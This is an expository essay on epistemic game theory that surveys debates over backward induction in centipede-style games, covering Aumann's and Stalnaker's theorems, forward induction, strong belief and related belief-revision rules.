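In *Epistemic Game Theory*, Pacuit and Roy (2012) describe two explanations Bob might consider for Ann's unexpected move. The move may have been irrational, or Ann may not believe both that Bob is rational and that he expects her to play rationally later. He might also suspect that her payoffs aren't what he thought, although the assumption of complete information rules this out.

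Bob doesn't need much doubt to change his mind. If he thinks Ann will pass again with probability r, then passing now and planning to take at move 4 is worth 4r + (1 − r) = 1 + 3r to him, while taking now is worth 2. He should therefore pass if r is above one third. Ann should pass at move 1 if she thinks the chance that Bob will pass is above one third. So her reason for taking at once depends on Bob's being confident that she would take at move 3, even though her passing at move 1 would give him grounds to doubt it. Game theorists call this the backward induction paradox.

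### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1995) gave the best-known defence of backward induction in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*. His model has a set of possible *states*, each specifying a strategy for every player. A player *knows* a claim if it is true in every state that the player can't distinguish from the actual one. Anything a player knows is therefore true, whereas a belief can be false. Players also know their own strategies.

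*A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* sets out Aumann's definition of rationality. Let hᵥ be a player's payoff if play starts from position v. The player is rational at v if there is no strategy t for which

the player knows that hᵥ(t, the others' strategies) > hᵥ(the player's own strategy, the others' strategies).

*Substantive rationality* requires a player's plan to be sound at every position where the player might have to move, including positions the player knows play won't reach. *Material rationality* requires this only at positions that play does reach. If Ann ends the game by taking at move 1, for example, her plan for move 3 must still be sound for her to be substantively rational, but it doesn't affect whether she is materially rational.

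This is a lenient standard, because it ignores probabilities. If Ann is 99% sure that Bob would take at move 2, she can pass and still count as rational, since she doesn't *know* that taking is better. Aumann nevertheless proved that in a finite game of perfect information without relevant ties, common knowledge of substantive rationality implies that everyone's strategy is the backward induction one. In the four-move game, the proof goes as follows:

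- At move 4, if Bob planned to pass, he would know that taking pays 4 instead of 3. He is rational, so he plans to take.
- Bob's rationality is common knowledge, and so is anything that follows from it. Ann therefore knows that he would take at move 4. If she planned to pass at move 3, she would know that taking pays 3 instead of 2, so she plans to take.
- Bob knows this too. If he planned to pass at move 2, he would know that taking pays 2 instead of 1, so he plans to take.
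- Ann knows that passing at move 1 would get her 0, so she takes and gets 1.

Common knowledge of rationality is a consistent assumption. The tutorial gives a one-state model in which every player plans to follow backward induction. The plans are common knowledge, and no player has a better one, so the players' rationality is common knowledge too.

The proof isn't in dispute. Capretta (2007), in *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality*, checked it with Coq, the program that changed Lescanne's mind about the dollar auction. Vestergaard, Lescanne and Ono had earlier derived backward induction from rationality alone, without common knowledge. Capretta calls that conclusion patently false and suspects their axioms were too strong. He seems right, since a rational Ann could pass at move 3 if she thought Bob might pass at move 4.

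Aumann's reply to the paradox is that if Ann passes, rationality wasn't common knowledge at the start, so the theorem doesn't apply. Similarly, a proof that a room can't flood as long as its door holds is still valid if the door fails and the room floods.

### What the critics objected to

In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, Binmore accepts that Aumann's conclusion follows from his premises but thinks Aumann analysed the wrong model. A rational player stays on the backward-induction path because of what would happen if she left it. Leaving it would be irrational, and the other players would be foolish to ignore that. A model of a player must therefore be "rich enough to encompass irrational behavior as well as rational behavior". Binmore also objects to Aumann's insistence that his theorem has no implications for play after a deviation, because we can't say that Ann is right to take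 unless we can say what would happen if she passed.

Aumann's model does cover what would follow a pass, because it includes Bob's plan for move 2. But Bob made this plan with the knowledge he had before the game. If seeing Ann pass would make him reconsider, Ann can know his plan without knowing how he would respond to a pass. I think this is the real gap between the theorem and the intuitive argument for taking at once.

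In work that began in 1988, the economist Philip Reny argued that rationality can't remain common belief throughout a game like this one. It may be common belief at the start, but a pass at move 1 ends that, as Bob found when he tried to keep all his assumptions. An argument therefore can't assume common belief in rationality at move 2.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argued in 1989 that the players can know too much for backward induction to work. To predict that Ann will take at move 3, Bob needs to know only that she is rational and that she knows he is. Her earlier pass doesn't contradict this, because she may not know how much he knows and may have hoped that he would pass. But if Bob also knows that Ann knows what he knows, her pass contradicts his knowledge, and he can no longer use it to predict her next move.

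Dekel and Gul divide the critics into two groups. Some, including Binmore and Stalnaker, think the standard models are incomplete. Others, including Bicchieri, think common knowledge of rationality is itself problematic or inconsistent in sequential games. Aumann's one-state model shows that the assumption is consistent at the start of play, but it does not cover what happens after a pass, because no player in the model ever passes.

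### A model in which Ann passes

Stalnaker showed that players can be rational, and have common belief in rationality, without following backward induction. Giacomo Bonanno gives an example of this kind in a 2015 handbook chapter, using a game that matches the four-move game except that it ends with payoffs of (2, 4) if Ann passes at move 3. With Bob's last move restored, the example works like this:

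| | Course of play |
| --- | --- |
| What Bob expects at the start | Ann takes at move 1 |
| What Bob expects once Ann has passed | He passes, Ann passes again, and he takes at move 4 |
| What Ann expects, and what happens | Ann passes, Bob passes, and Ann takes at move 3 |

Bob and Ann both choose rationally. After Ann passes, Bob expects 4 from passing and would get only 2 by taking. Ann foresees his mistaken expectation and gets 3, the most she can get if Bob would take at move 4.

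The players also start with common belief in rationality. Bob expects Ann to take at once because he thinks she expects him to take at move 2, which would make taking rational for her. Ann knows he thinks this. Neither player is wrong about whether the other is rational, but Bob is initially wrong about what Ann will do and what she expects him to do. The result isn't even a Nash equilibrium outcome, since Ann takes at once in every Nash equilibrium of this game.

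Bob can still believe that Ann is rational after she passes at move 3 if he gives up the belief that she thinks he is rational. Passing would be rational for her if she thought he was at least as likely to pass at move 4 as to take, because her expected payoff would then be at least ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3.

### Knowledge and revisable belief

Common knowledge would rule out this example. In *On the Centipede Game*, Aumann (1998) proved that common knowledge of material rationality is enough to make the first player in a centipede game take at once. Because the result assumes only material rationality, it avoids the objection that substantive rationality concerns choices nobody will ever make.

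In his proof, Aumann examines the move just before the last one that play can reach. Let m be the latest move that play reaches in any state where material rationality is common knowledge, and suppose m comes after move 1. Whoever moves at m takes, either because play never goes further or, if m is move 4, because Bob prefers a payoff of 4 to one of 3. The player who moved just before m knew this and would have got one unit more by taking. Passing was therefore irrational, which contradicts material rationality, so m must be move 1.

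In the example where Ann passes, play gets as far as move 3, so by this reasoning Bob should have taken at move 2. He didn't because the pass overturned his initial belief, and his new belief allowed play to reach move 4. Knowledge can't be overturned like this, because in Aumann's model Bob learns by ruling out states and keeps everything he knew before. If he *knew* that Ann would take at move 1, she would take, and he would never see her pass.

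It also matters when a player's knowledge counts. Aumann shows this with three states, which also work in the four-move game:

| State | Ann's plan | Bob's plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α | Pass, then take at move 3 | Pass, then take at move 4 |
| β | Take at move 1, but pass at move 3 | Pass, then take at move 4 |
| γ | Take at move 1, but pass at move 3 | Take at move 2 |

Before play, Bob can't tell α from β, and Ann can't tell β from γ. In state α, Bob passes and Ann then takes, leaving him with 1 instead of 2. His plan was rational given what he knew at the start, because the state might have been β, in which Ann would pass at move 3. But when he moves, he has already seen her pass, so he knows that the state is α and that she will take next. In his 1998 theorem, Aumann therefore judges each choice by what the player knows when making it. He remarks that "this area is very tricky" and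 that he had made mistakes in it more than once.

The theorem doesn't extend to all games of perfect information. Pacuit and Roy discuss a game in which Ann and Bob have exactly the same interests. Ann moves first and third, Bob moves second, and each can stop or continue.

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 1 |
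| Ann stops at move 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 3 |

By backward induction, both players continue and get 3 each. But suppose it is common knowledge that Ann will stop at move 1 and that Bob would stop at move 2. Ann is right to stop, because she gets 2 by stopping and would get 1 if she continued. Bob never moves, so he is materially rational whatever he plans. They can therefore end up with 2 each even when material rationality is common knowledge.

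### Two readings of "if Ann were to continue"

In the game with shared interests, Aumann's substantive rationality rules out Bob's plan to stop, because if Bob knows that Ann would continue at move 3, he knows that continuing would pay him 3 and stopping only 1. Stalnaker instead judges whether Bob would be rational at move 2 by imagining that Ann really does continue at move 1. That would surprise Bob, and he might wonder whether she would also do something unexpected at move 3. If he thought she was more than two-thirds likely to stop there, his best choice would be to stop at move 2.

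At a 1998 conference on rationality and knowledge, Aumann stated a theorem that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies backward induction, and Stalnaker then stated a theorem that it doesn't. Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* shows that both were right, although they were apparently using the same definitions. They differed over how to interpret the *counterfactual*, the claim about what would be true if play reached a position that it doesn't reach.

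For each state and position, Halpern's model adds a rule that picks out the nearest state in which play reaches that position. If play already reaches the position, the nearest state is the actual one. Otherwise, the nearest state keeps everyone's plans for the rest of the game but may change what the players know about those plans. Bob is substantively rational in Stalnaker's sense if his choice at each of his positions is rational given what he would know in the nearest state where he has to make it.

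In the game with shared interests, the nearest state in which Bob gets a turn can be one where Ann would still continue at move 3 but Bob no longer knows it, so it is rational for him to stop. Ann knows he would stop, so she stops first, and all of this can be common knowledge.

Halpern then adds the condition that a surprise creates no new doubts about the rest of the game. If Bob considers something possible about later moves after the surprise, he must have considered it possible before. With this condition, common knowledge of substantive rationality implies backward induction on Stalnaker's reading too. Pacuit and Roy describe Aumann's theorem as a special case in which the players' knowledge about later moves stays fixed.

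Bonanno raises a more basic question about what a strategy means at a position that a player's own choice rules out. Suppose Ann's strategy is to take at move 1 and pass at move 3. She can choose to take, but it is unclear how she could also choose to pass at a move she has made impossible. The second part of the strategy might describe what she would do, or only what Bob thinks she would do. These can differ, and Bob's decision depends on what he thinks. Bonanno prefers to represent them separately. In *An epistemic characterization of generalized backward induction* (2013), he uses models in which the players' beliefs change as the game proceeds.

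### Rationality at later moves only

Balkenborg and Winter (1997), in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, found that backward induction requires much less than common knowledge of rationality. Their condition, *forward knowledge of rationality*, concerns only moves that are still to come. In the four-move game, it builds up from the end:

- Bob is rational at move 4.
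- Ann is rational at move 3 and knows the previous statement.
- Bob is rational at move 2 and knows the previous statement.
- Ann is rational at move 1 and knows the previous statement.

Bob doesn't need an opinion here about Ann's choice at move 1. If she passes, he can conclude that passing was irrational and still know that she will be rational at move 3. Balkenborg and Winter suspect that assumptions about earlier moves cause the contradictions other authors found, and that forward knowledge may avoid them.

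The condition is also necessary, in the sense that any other condition stated purely in terms of knowledge and rationality must imply it to guarantee backward induction in every game with the same order of moves. To prove this, Balkenborg and Winter take any pattern of who knows what and who is rational in which states, and construct a game with that pattern in which the players follow backward induction only in the states where forward knowledge holds. A condition that held in any other state would not guarantee backward induction in that game.

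A particular game may require weaker assumptions. For instance, if one option is best for the first player whatever happens later, that player doesn't need to know anything about the second player, so it is enough that both are rational.

Forward knowledge is a less plausible assumption when the same person moves more than once. Balkenborg and Winter first prove their result for games in which each player moves only once, then extend it by treating rationality as a property of a decision instead of a person. Ann may then be irrational at move 1 and rational at move 3. This is logically consistent, but people usually predict what someone will do partly from what that person has already done.

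Baltag, Smets and Zvesper reached a similar position in 2009 with *dynamic rationality*. They judge a player only by the choices that are still open, so the meaning of "Ann is rational" changes as the game proceeds. It can be false when she passes at move 1 and true afterwards, because that choice is no longer open. Their players have a *stable* belief in rationality, which survives whatever happens during play. If the players are rational and this stable belief is common knowledge, they follow backward induction. Bob can admit that Ann has just made a mistake and still believe that she will be rational from now on. This removes the contradiction from the paradox, but it doesn't give Bob a reason for that belief.

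### What a pass is evidence of

De Bruin (2008), in *Common Knowledge of Rationality in Extensive Games*, criticises both Aumann's defence of backward induction and Reny's rejection of it. He thinks Aumann's defence treats a game as a single event but uses a principle of rationality that doesn't fit that view. Reny treats a game as a series of moments, and de Bruin thinks this leads to rejecting backward induction only if players revise their beliefs in implausible ways.

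The criticism of Aumann has some force, because if the players choose complete strategies once and for all, it is hard to see why a choice at a move they know will never come must be rational. The criticism of Reny's side seems less convincing, at least in the four-move game. Bob needs to think only that someone who has passed once has more than a one-in-three chance of passing again, which is hardly a strange belief.

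Much of the argument between Aumann and Stalnaker was about definitions. Once we specify whether the players have knowledge or revisable beliefs, at which positions they are assumed to be rational, and what an unexpected move may lead them to revise, we can prove whether backward induction follows. Whether common knowledge of rationality is consistent also depends on the definition, since it can hold before the first move but not after a player passes.

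What Bob should infer from the pass depends on why people like Ann depart from backward induction. Better definitions won't settle that, which is why Binmore also wants a model of irrational behaviour. If Ann's hand slipped, her mistake has little bearing on move 3, and Bob should take. If she passed because she misunderstands the game, or because she expects him to pass, she may well pass again. A slip also becomes a less credible explanation in a longer game, where Bob might have to believe that Ann's hand had slipped at ten turns in a row.

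Binmore and Aumann also disagree about how much the case of perfect common knowledge can teach us about real players. Balkenborg and Winter note that Aumann had shown in 1992 that a small lapse from common knowledge of rationality can lead to very different play. Binmore denies that the break has to be so sharp. He prefers a Nash equilibrium in which Ann takes at once but Bob would pass at move 2 with probability one third. In the four-move game, if Bob would then take at move 4, this probability makes Ann indifferent between taking at once and passing, so she would pass if she became even slightly more optimistic about Bob.

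## Three rules for revising beliefs during play

Common belief in rationality before the first move doesn't determine what Bob should think once Ann has surprised him. To determine this, game theorists can give each player a belief for every position in the game, add a rule about what the player continues to believe after a surprise, and work out which strategies fit the rule. Three such rules have been especially influential.

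### A belief for every position

A *conditional belief system* gives a player one belief for each position. Bob's belief at a position consists of probabilities for those of Ann's strategies that could have led there. He forms it by Bayes' rule whenever he can. Suppose position h′ comes after position h, and E is a set of Ann's strategies that allow play to reach h′. Then

μ(E | h′) = μ(E | h) ÷ μ(h′ | h), if μ(h′ | h) is above zero,

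where μ(E | h) is the probability Bob gives E at h, and μ(h′ | h) is the probability he gives at h to all of Ann's strategies that allow h′.

For example, Bob might start the four-move game 90% sure that Ann will take at once, with a 9% chance that she will pass and then take at move 3 and a 1% chance that she will pass twice. If she passes, he updates the chances of those last two strategies to 90% and 10%. But if he had been certain that she would take at once, Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero after she passed. He would then have to form a new belief, and the rule would allow any split of probability between her two remaining strategies.

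Battigalli, Catonini and Manili (2021), in *Belief change, Rationality, and Strategic Reasoning in Sequential Games*, call the first process updating and the second revision. They ask how strictly a theorist should restrict revision. Suppose Ann goes left or right while Bob decides whether to quit, and she is sure he will quit. If he carries on, may her new opinion of him depend on which way she went, even though she has learned the same thing about him in both cases? Some definitions of a belief system allow this and others forbid it. They show that the choice of definition doesn't change which strategies survive under any of the three rules. If Ann goes right, what she would have believed after going left doesn't affect whether her later moves are sensible.

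A strategy is *sequentially rational* if, at every position the strategy doesn't prevent, the rest of it is a best reply to the player's belief there. Bob's plan to pass twice isn't sequentially rational, because at move 4 he would get 4 by taking but only 3 by passing. The plan was rationalizable when we judged it only by his beliefs before the first move.

### Rationality at the start only

The weakest rule, common initial belief in rationality, requires common belief that everyone is sequentially rational, but only before the first move. After an unexpected move, players may believe anything that fits what they have seen.

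The economist Elchanan Ben-Porath worked out the consequences for games of perfect information in 1997. Ties aside, the possible endings are those that survive a procedure named after Eddie Dekel and Drew Fudenberg:

- Remove every weakly dominated strategy, once.
- Then remove strictly dominated strategies repeatedly until none are left.

In the four-move game, the first step removes Bob's plan to pass twice. Ann's plan to pass twice is then strictly dominated by a mixed strategy in which she takes at once with probability 1/4 and otherwise passes and takes at move 3. The mixture gives her 0.25 instead of 0 if Bob takes at move 2, and 2.5 instead of 2 if he plans to wait until move 4.

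The procedure stops there. Ann may take at once, or pass and take at move 3. Bob may take at move 2, or pass and take at move 4. Both of Bob's plans give him nothing if Ann takes at once, so neither strictly dominates the other. The game can therefore end at move 1, 2 or 3. It ends at move 3 in the earlier example, where Ann passes, Bob passes and Ann takes.

Bob passes in that example only because he initially gave Ann's pass zero probability. If he had given it even a tiny probability, Bayes' rule would have preserved his certainty that she is rational and believes he is rational. He would then have expected her to take at move 3, so he would have taken first. Ben-Porath also studied players whose initial beliefs contain such a "grain of truth" about each other. According to *Forward induction reasoning revisited* (Battigalli and Friedenberg, 2012), the game then ends in a Nash equilibrium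 outcome, which here means that Ann takes at once.

### Rationality from now on

Under *common belief in future rationality*, each player believes at every position that the others will choose rationally there and at all later positions, that the others always believe the same about their own opponents, and so on. The rule does not restrict beliefs about past moves. It resembles the forward knowledge of Balkenborg and Winter, but it uses probabilities and applies to games with simultaneous moves.

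Perea (2018), in *Tutorial on Epistemic Game Theory*, sets out a matching procedure called backward dominance. It keeps a separate list of strategies for each position, starting with all those that could lead there. Whenever a strategy is strictly dominated at a position where its owner moves, we remove it from the list for that position and for every earlier one, but not from the lists for later positions. In the four-move game this takes four steps:

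1. At move 4, Bob's plan to pass twice gives him 3 instead of 4, so we remove it everywhere.
2. At move 3, Ann can now expect only that Bob will take at move 4. Her plan to pass twice gives her 2 instead of 3, so we remove it from the lists for moves 1 to 3.
3. At move 2, Bob can expect only that Ann will take at move 3. Waiting until move 4 would give him 1 instead of 2, so we remove that plan from the lists for moves 1 and 2.
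4. At move 1, Ann can expect only that Bob will take at move 2, so she takes at once.

Ann's plan to pass twice stays on the list for move 4, because play can't get there unless she has passed twice. The rule avoids the backward induction paradox because Bob, if he reaches move 4, can accept that Ann made a mistake without giving up any belief the rule requires.

Perea shows that in games of perfect information, the surviving strategies are exactly those of backward induction. The order of removal doesn't affect the final result, and at least one strategy for each player remains on every list. Penta notes in *Backward Induction Reasoning beyond Backward Induction* (2024) that theorists also appeal to the logic of backward induction in games without perfect information. Backward dominance makes that logic precise for such games.

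One of Perea's examples, with the names changed, shows how. Ann and Bob both want a job painting a house. Each will privately quote the owner a price of 200, 300, 400 or 500 euros, and the owner will hire whoever is cheaper, or toss a coin if the prices are equal. But first Ann can accept another job that pays 350, which would let Bob paint the house for 500. Suppose Bob learns that she has refused the other job.

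Under common belief in future rationality, Bob ignores Ann's refusal of the other job and thinks only about the prices. Asking 500 is strictly dominated by a mixture of asking 400 most of the time and 200 occasionally. Once neither player can expect the other to ask 500, a similar mixture of 300 and 200 dominates 400. Then 200 dominates 300, so Bob asks 200. Ann expects this, so she should have taken the other job.

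### Looking for a reason

Bob might instead ask why Ann refused 350 euros. Asking 200 or 300 couldn't have earned her more than that. Asking 500 would win her the job only if he also asked 500 and she won the toss, so it would earn her at most 250 on average. Only a price of 400 could have justified her refusal, so he should undercut her by asking 300.

*Forward induction* uses a player's past moves to predict later ones. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2001), in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, base it on *strong belief*. A player strongly believes a claim if the player believes it at every position that doesn't contradict it. Battigalli and Siniscalchi compare such a claim to a "working hypothesis", which the player drops only when the evidence rules it out.

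They then define degrees of strategic sophistication:

- A player has degree 1 if the player is sequentially rational.
- A player has degree n + 1 if the player has degree n and strongly believes that the others have degree n.

Rationality and *common strong belief in rationality* together mean that every player has every degree. Suppose Ann makes an unexpected move that rules out degree 4. Bob then assumes that she has degree 3 if her moves are consistent with it, or else degree 2, and so on. Battigalli named this the best-rationalization principle, because Bob always credits Ann with as much sophistication as her behaviour permits.

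The degrees have to build on one another in this way because separate requirements, though simpler, can conflict. Suppose Bob had to strongly believe that Ann is rational and, separately, strongly believe that she strongly believes he is rational. In the painting game, each claim on its own is compatible with her refusal, so he would have to keep believing both after she refused. He can't, because a rational Ann would refuse only if she thought he might irrationally ask 500.

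The matching elimination procedure is *extensive-form rationalizability*, which Pearce introduced in 1984. In each round, a strategy survives if it is sequentially rational for some permitted belief system. A belief system is permitted if, at every position, the player is certain that the other is using one of the strategies that have survived the most rounds so far among those that could have led there.

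In the four-move game, the rounds go as follows:

- **Round 1.** We remove Bob's plan to pass twice, which isn't sequentially rational. All of Ann's strategies survive, since she might still expect him to pass twice.
- **Round 2.** At move 3, Ann must now believe that Bob will take at move 4, so we remove her plan to pass twice.
- **Round 3.** At move 2, Bob must believe that Ann is using her only remaining strategy that passes at move 1. In that strategy she takes at move 3, so he takes at move 2.
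- **Round 4.** Ann expects Bob to take at move 2, so she takes at once.

Initial belief in rationality allowed everything that survives round 2. This rule differs in round 3, where Bob must still believe that Ann is rational after she passes.

If Ann does pass, Bob concludes that she is rational and believes he is rational, but wrongly expected him to pass. Someone who made that error would take at move 3, so he takes now. Unlike common belief in future rationality, this explanation gives Bob a reason for his prediction about her next move. It would not cover a second pass, however. Bob could then still call Ann rational only by supposing that she thought he might irrationally pass at move 4.

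The argument uses only the players' rankings of the endings, not the sizes of their payoffs. Guarino (2023), in *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction*, develops forward induction for games where only these rankings are given, and finds that it still selects the backward induction outcome under perfect information.

### The same ending with a different plan

Strong belief doesn't always lead to the backward induction plan, even when it leads to the same ending. Battigalli and Siniscalchi show this with a game from Philip Reny that has the same order of moves as the four-move game.

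| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann takes at move 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Bob takes at move 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ann takes at move 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob takes at move 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Nobody takes | 4 | 0 |

By backward induction, each player would take at every turn. Under common strong belief in rationality, Ann also takes at once. But suppose she passes. If she is rational, she can't be planning to take at move 3, because that would give her at most 2 and she has already turned down 3, so she must be hoping for the 4 at the end. Bob should therefore pass, wait for her to pass again and take at move 4, which gives him 3 instead of 2.

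Ann gains nothing from misleading Bob in this way, because a rational Bob would take at move 4 and leave her with nothing. So she still takes her 3 at the start.

### A coordination game that Ann may decline

The choice of rule can also change how a game ends. Suppose Ann can decline to play, which gives both players 2, or enter a coordination game in which she and Bob move simultaneously. Her payoffs are listed first.

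| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann plays up | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann plays down | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Entering and playing down gives Ann at most 1, so a rational Ann would never do it. Entering and playing up is rational if she thinks the chance that Bob will play left is at least two thirds.

With strong belief, Bob sees Ann enter and concludes that she is aiming for 3, so he plays left. Ann foresees this, so she enters and plays up, and the payoffs are (3, 1). In one subgame-perfect equilibrium, Ann declines because Bob would play right. Strong belief rules this out because no rational explanation of her entry would support his playing right.

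Under belief in future rationality, Bob learns nothing from Ann's entry. He may think she expects him to play right and will play down herself, even though, with that expectation, she would have done better to decline. Either of his moves could be a best reply, so Ann may enter or decline. If she enters, they may miscoordinate and get nothing.

The results for the four-move game, Reny's version and the coordination game are:

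| What players believe | Four-move game | Reny's version | Coordination game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rationality at the start | Ann takes at move 1 or 3, Bob at 2 or 4 | Ann takes at move 1, Bob at 2 or 4 | Ann declines, or enters and plays up; Bob plays left or right |
| Future rationality | Ann takes at move 1, Bob at 2 | Ann takes at move 1, Bob at 2 | Ann declines, or enters and plays up; Bob plays left or right |
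| Strong belief in rationality | Ann takes at move 1, Bob at 2 | Ann takes at move 1, Bob at 4 | Ann enters and plays up; Bob plays left |

In the 1980s and 1990s, theorists usually modelled forward induction by adding conditions to an equilibrium concept, often sequential equilibrium. *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* (2010) argues that this can't work in general, because sequential equilibrium already contains a form of backward reasoning. In the painting game, for example, once Ann has refused the other job, the only equilibrium is for both players to ask 200. Adding conditions can only remove equilibria, so no refinement of sequential equilibrium has Bob asking 300.

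It is hard to say which rule is right in the coordination game. Forward induction seems reasonable if Ann has thought carefully about whether to enter. But if people often enter by accident or out of curiosity, Bob shouldn't infer much from her entry. Battigalli and Siniscalchi don't claim that strong belief is the correct rule, and they say it involves rather strong assumptions about how players revise their beliefs. In *Common belief in future and restricted past rationality*, Becerril-Borja and Perea study an intermediate position, in which players believe that their opponents will be rational in the future and have been rational in a restricted way in the past.

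Forward induction doesn't settle every game of this kind either. In the earlier game where Ann could send Bob a sealed envelope, sending it shows that she expects him to say red. It doesn't show which card she put in, because she would get 3 with either card if he said red, so forward induction rules out neither of his answers.

### Why strong belief isn't monotone

A player can strongly believe a claim without strongly believing what follows from it, which can't happen with ordinary belief. In the coordination game, let E be the claim that Ann is rational and expects Bob to play right, and let F be the claim that she is rational. E implies F. If Bob strongly believes E, he expects Ann to decline. If she enters, E must be false, so strong belief in E no longer restricts what he thinks. He may then decide that she is irrational, which strong belief in F would rule out, because a rational Ann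 might enter.

Tarski's theorem therefore doesn't apply. For games without timing, it guaranteed that all self-justifying collections of strategies fit inside a single largest one. Battigalli and Friedenberg define a similar collection for strong belief. Each strategy in it must be sequentially rational for a belief system that strongly believes the other player will stay within the collection, and the collection must contain every other strategy that the same belief system would make sequentially rational. The coordination game has three such collections:

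- Ann declines, and Bob would play right.
- Ann declines, and Bob would play left or right.
- Ann enters and plays up, and Bob plays left.

No such collection contains all three. If a collection contains "enter and play up", Bob must expect her to play up when he sees her enter, and playing right is no longer justified. So combining the collections removes the beliefs that supported some of them.

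Extensive-form rationalizability avoids the problem by starting with all the strategies, removing as many as possible in each round, and never restoring one. In a finite game the process must stop, and each player always has at least one strategy left.

Jing Chen and Silvio Micali showed that removing strategies in a different order doesn't change the possible endings, although it may change which plans survive for positions that play never reaches. Perea later gave another proof, and *On non-monotonic strategic reasoning* (Catonini, 2018) gives a third. Perea's proof relies on a limited kind of monotonicity. Removing strategies can loosen the restrictions on a player's beliefs only at positions that the remaining strategies don't reach. Along the paths that are still possible, strong belief in a smaller set of strategies remains the more demanding condition.

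Order independence also helps explain why strong belief and backward induction agree so often. Catonini points out that one can treat a version of the backward procedure as a sequence of such removals that stops early. Continuing until nothing more can be removed leaves the endings that strong belief allows, so these must be among the endings that the backward procedure left. In a game of perfect information without relevant ties, the backward procedure leaves only one ending, so strong belief must lead to it too. Battigalli first proved this agreement in 1997 by a different method.

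This seems to be the best available defence of the backward induction outcome against the paradox. It doesn't require Bob to ignore what Ann has done or to think she did it by mistake. But it defends only the outcome, and in Reny's game it contradicts the reasoning that backward induction uses to reach that outcome.

### When some beliefs are excluded

These results assume that the players might hold any beliefs about one another. In practice, a shared history or a social convention may rule out some beliefs. Battigalli and Friedenberg illustrate this with a "lady's choice" convention in a game like the coordination game above, where the man may decline to play. Everyone is sure that the lady will try for her own best payoff if she gets to move, and everyone knows that everyone is sure of this.

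To apply this to the coordination game above, we reverse the roles. Everyone is sure that Bob will play right, so Ann declines. If she enters anyway, Bob can't explain it by supposing that she expected left, because the convention rules out that belief. He has to conclude that she is irrational, and he is then free to play right. Ann declining is therefore the only possible ending, although strong belief excluded it when all beliefs were allowed. Allowing players more beliefs can thus rule out an ending, because they can then explain moves that they would otherwise have dismissed as irrational.

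The prediction for the four-move game is more robust. Battigalli and Friedenberg prove that in games of perfect information that meet Marx and Swinkels's condition on indifference, common strong belief in rationality always leads to the same ending as some Nash equilibrium, whichever beliefs are excluded. In the four-move game, that means Ann takes at once.

A direct argument gives the same answer. Suppose Bob might pass at move 2 and take at move 4. If play reached move 3, Ann would have to believe he was following this plan, so she would take. Then if Ann passed at move 1, Bob would have to expect her to take at move 3, so he would take at move 2, which contradicts the supposition. Bob therefore never passes, and Ann has no reason to pass.

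A Nash equilibrium outcome can differ from the backward induction outcome. In the earlier game with shared interests, suppose everyone is certain that Bob would stop at his turn. Ann would then be irrational to continue, so if she did, Bob could fear that she would act irrationally again and stop at move 3. Both players can therefore still get 2 instead of 3.

This depends on Ann moving twice. Battigalli and Friedenberg also consider a version in which a third player, Charlie, moves last. If Bob judges Ann's and Charlie's rationality separately, a mistake by Ann gives him no reason to doubt Charlie, so he continues, and so does Ann. If Bob instead strongly believes only the combined claim that Ann and Charlie are both rational, her mistake refutes the whole claim, and the bad ending becomes possible again. In *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*, Asheim (2022) builds a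 similar independence into the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure by requiring each player's beliefs about different opponents to be statistically independent.

### Which belief to give up

A surprise can make two of Bob's initial beliefs incompatible, one about Ann's rationality and the other about what she expects. Someone who applies strong belief then has to decide which takes priority. *Rationalizability and Epistemic Priority Orderings* (Catonini, 2017) gives an example in which Ann can bribe Bob, a public official.

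| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann offers no bribe | 0 | 0 |
| Ann offers a bribe and Bob reports her | −2 | 0 |
| Bob accepts and Ann confesses to a prosecutor | −1 | −3 |
| Bob accepts and Ann carries out her plan | 1 | 1 |

Suppose both players start out believing that Ann is sure Bob would report her. If she is rational, she won't offer a bribe. If she offers one anyway, Bob has to give up either the belief that she is rational or the belief that she was sure he would report her.

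If he decides that Ann is irrational, he may worry that she will confess later, so it makes sense to report her. Her original expectation that he would report her was then reasonable, and she should offer no bribe. If he still thinks she is rational, he concludes that she expected him to accept and will carry out her plan, so he accepts. Ann can work this out in advance, so she can't remain sure that he would report her.

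Catonini suggests that the first response fits a convention people actually follow, such as a well-known tradition of honest officials, while the second fits a mere announcement. If Bob has only said he would report a bribe, her offer probably means she didn't believe him. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so the prediction depends on something the game tree leaves out. For agreements that nobody can enforce, Catonini thinks players are more likely to stop believing that the other person trusted the agreement than to stop believing that the other person is rational.

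The choice of priority sometimes makes no difference. In the 2018 paper, Catonini considers players who have agreed only on how the game should go, and not on what to do if someone breaks the agreement. Both priorities then allow the same endings. All of these endings are also possible under strong belief with no agreement, so the agreement can rule out endings but cannot add any. According to Catonini, the problem comes from fixed beliefs about what would happen off the path. Once the other player's behaviour there no longer matters to the rest of the procedure, a player does not have to check whether those beliefs are compatible with rationality.

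### Cautious players

All three rules let players be certain of things that may turn out to be false. A cautious player would never rule anything out completely. Heifetz and colleagues (2021) proposed *prudent rationalizability* for such players, defining it as a procedure for removing strategies. *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (De Vito, 2025) restates it in terms of the players' beliefs.

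De Vito uses *infinitesimals*, which are numbers greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. With them, a player can regard one strategy as infinitely less likely than another without treating it as impossible. In De Vito's cautious version of strong belief, a player regards every strategy that fits a claim as infinitely more likely than all the strategies that don't, as long as the evidence hasn't ruled the claim out. Like ordinary strong belief, this version isn't monotone.

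De Vito proves that the surviving strategies are exactly those left by removing all weakly dominated strategies in every round. This gives iterated weak dominance a justification it seemed to lack in the four-move game, where Bob ended up with no reason to prefer one plan to another.

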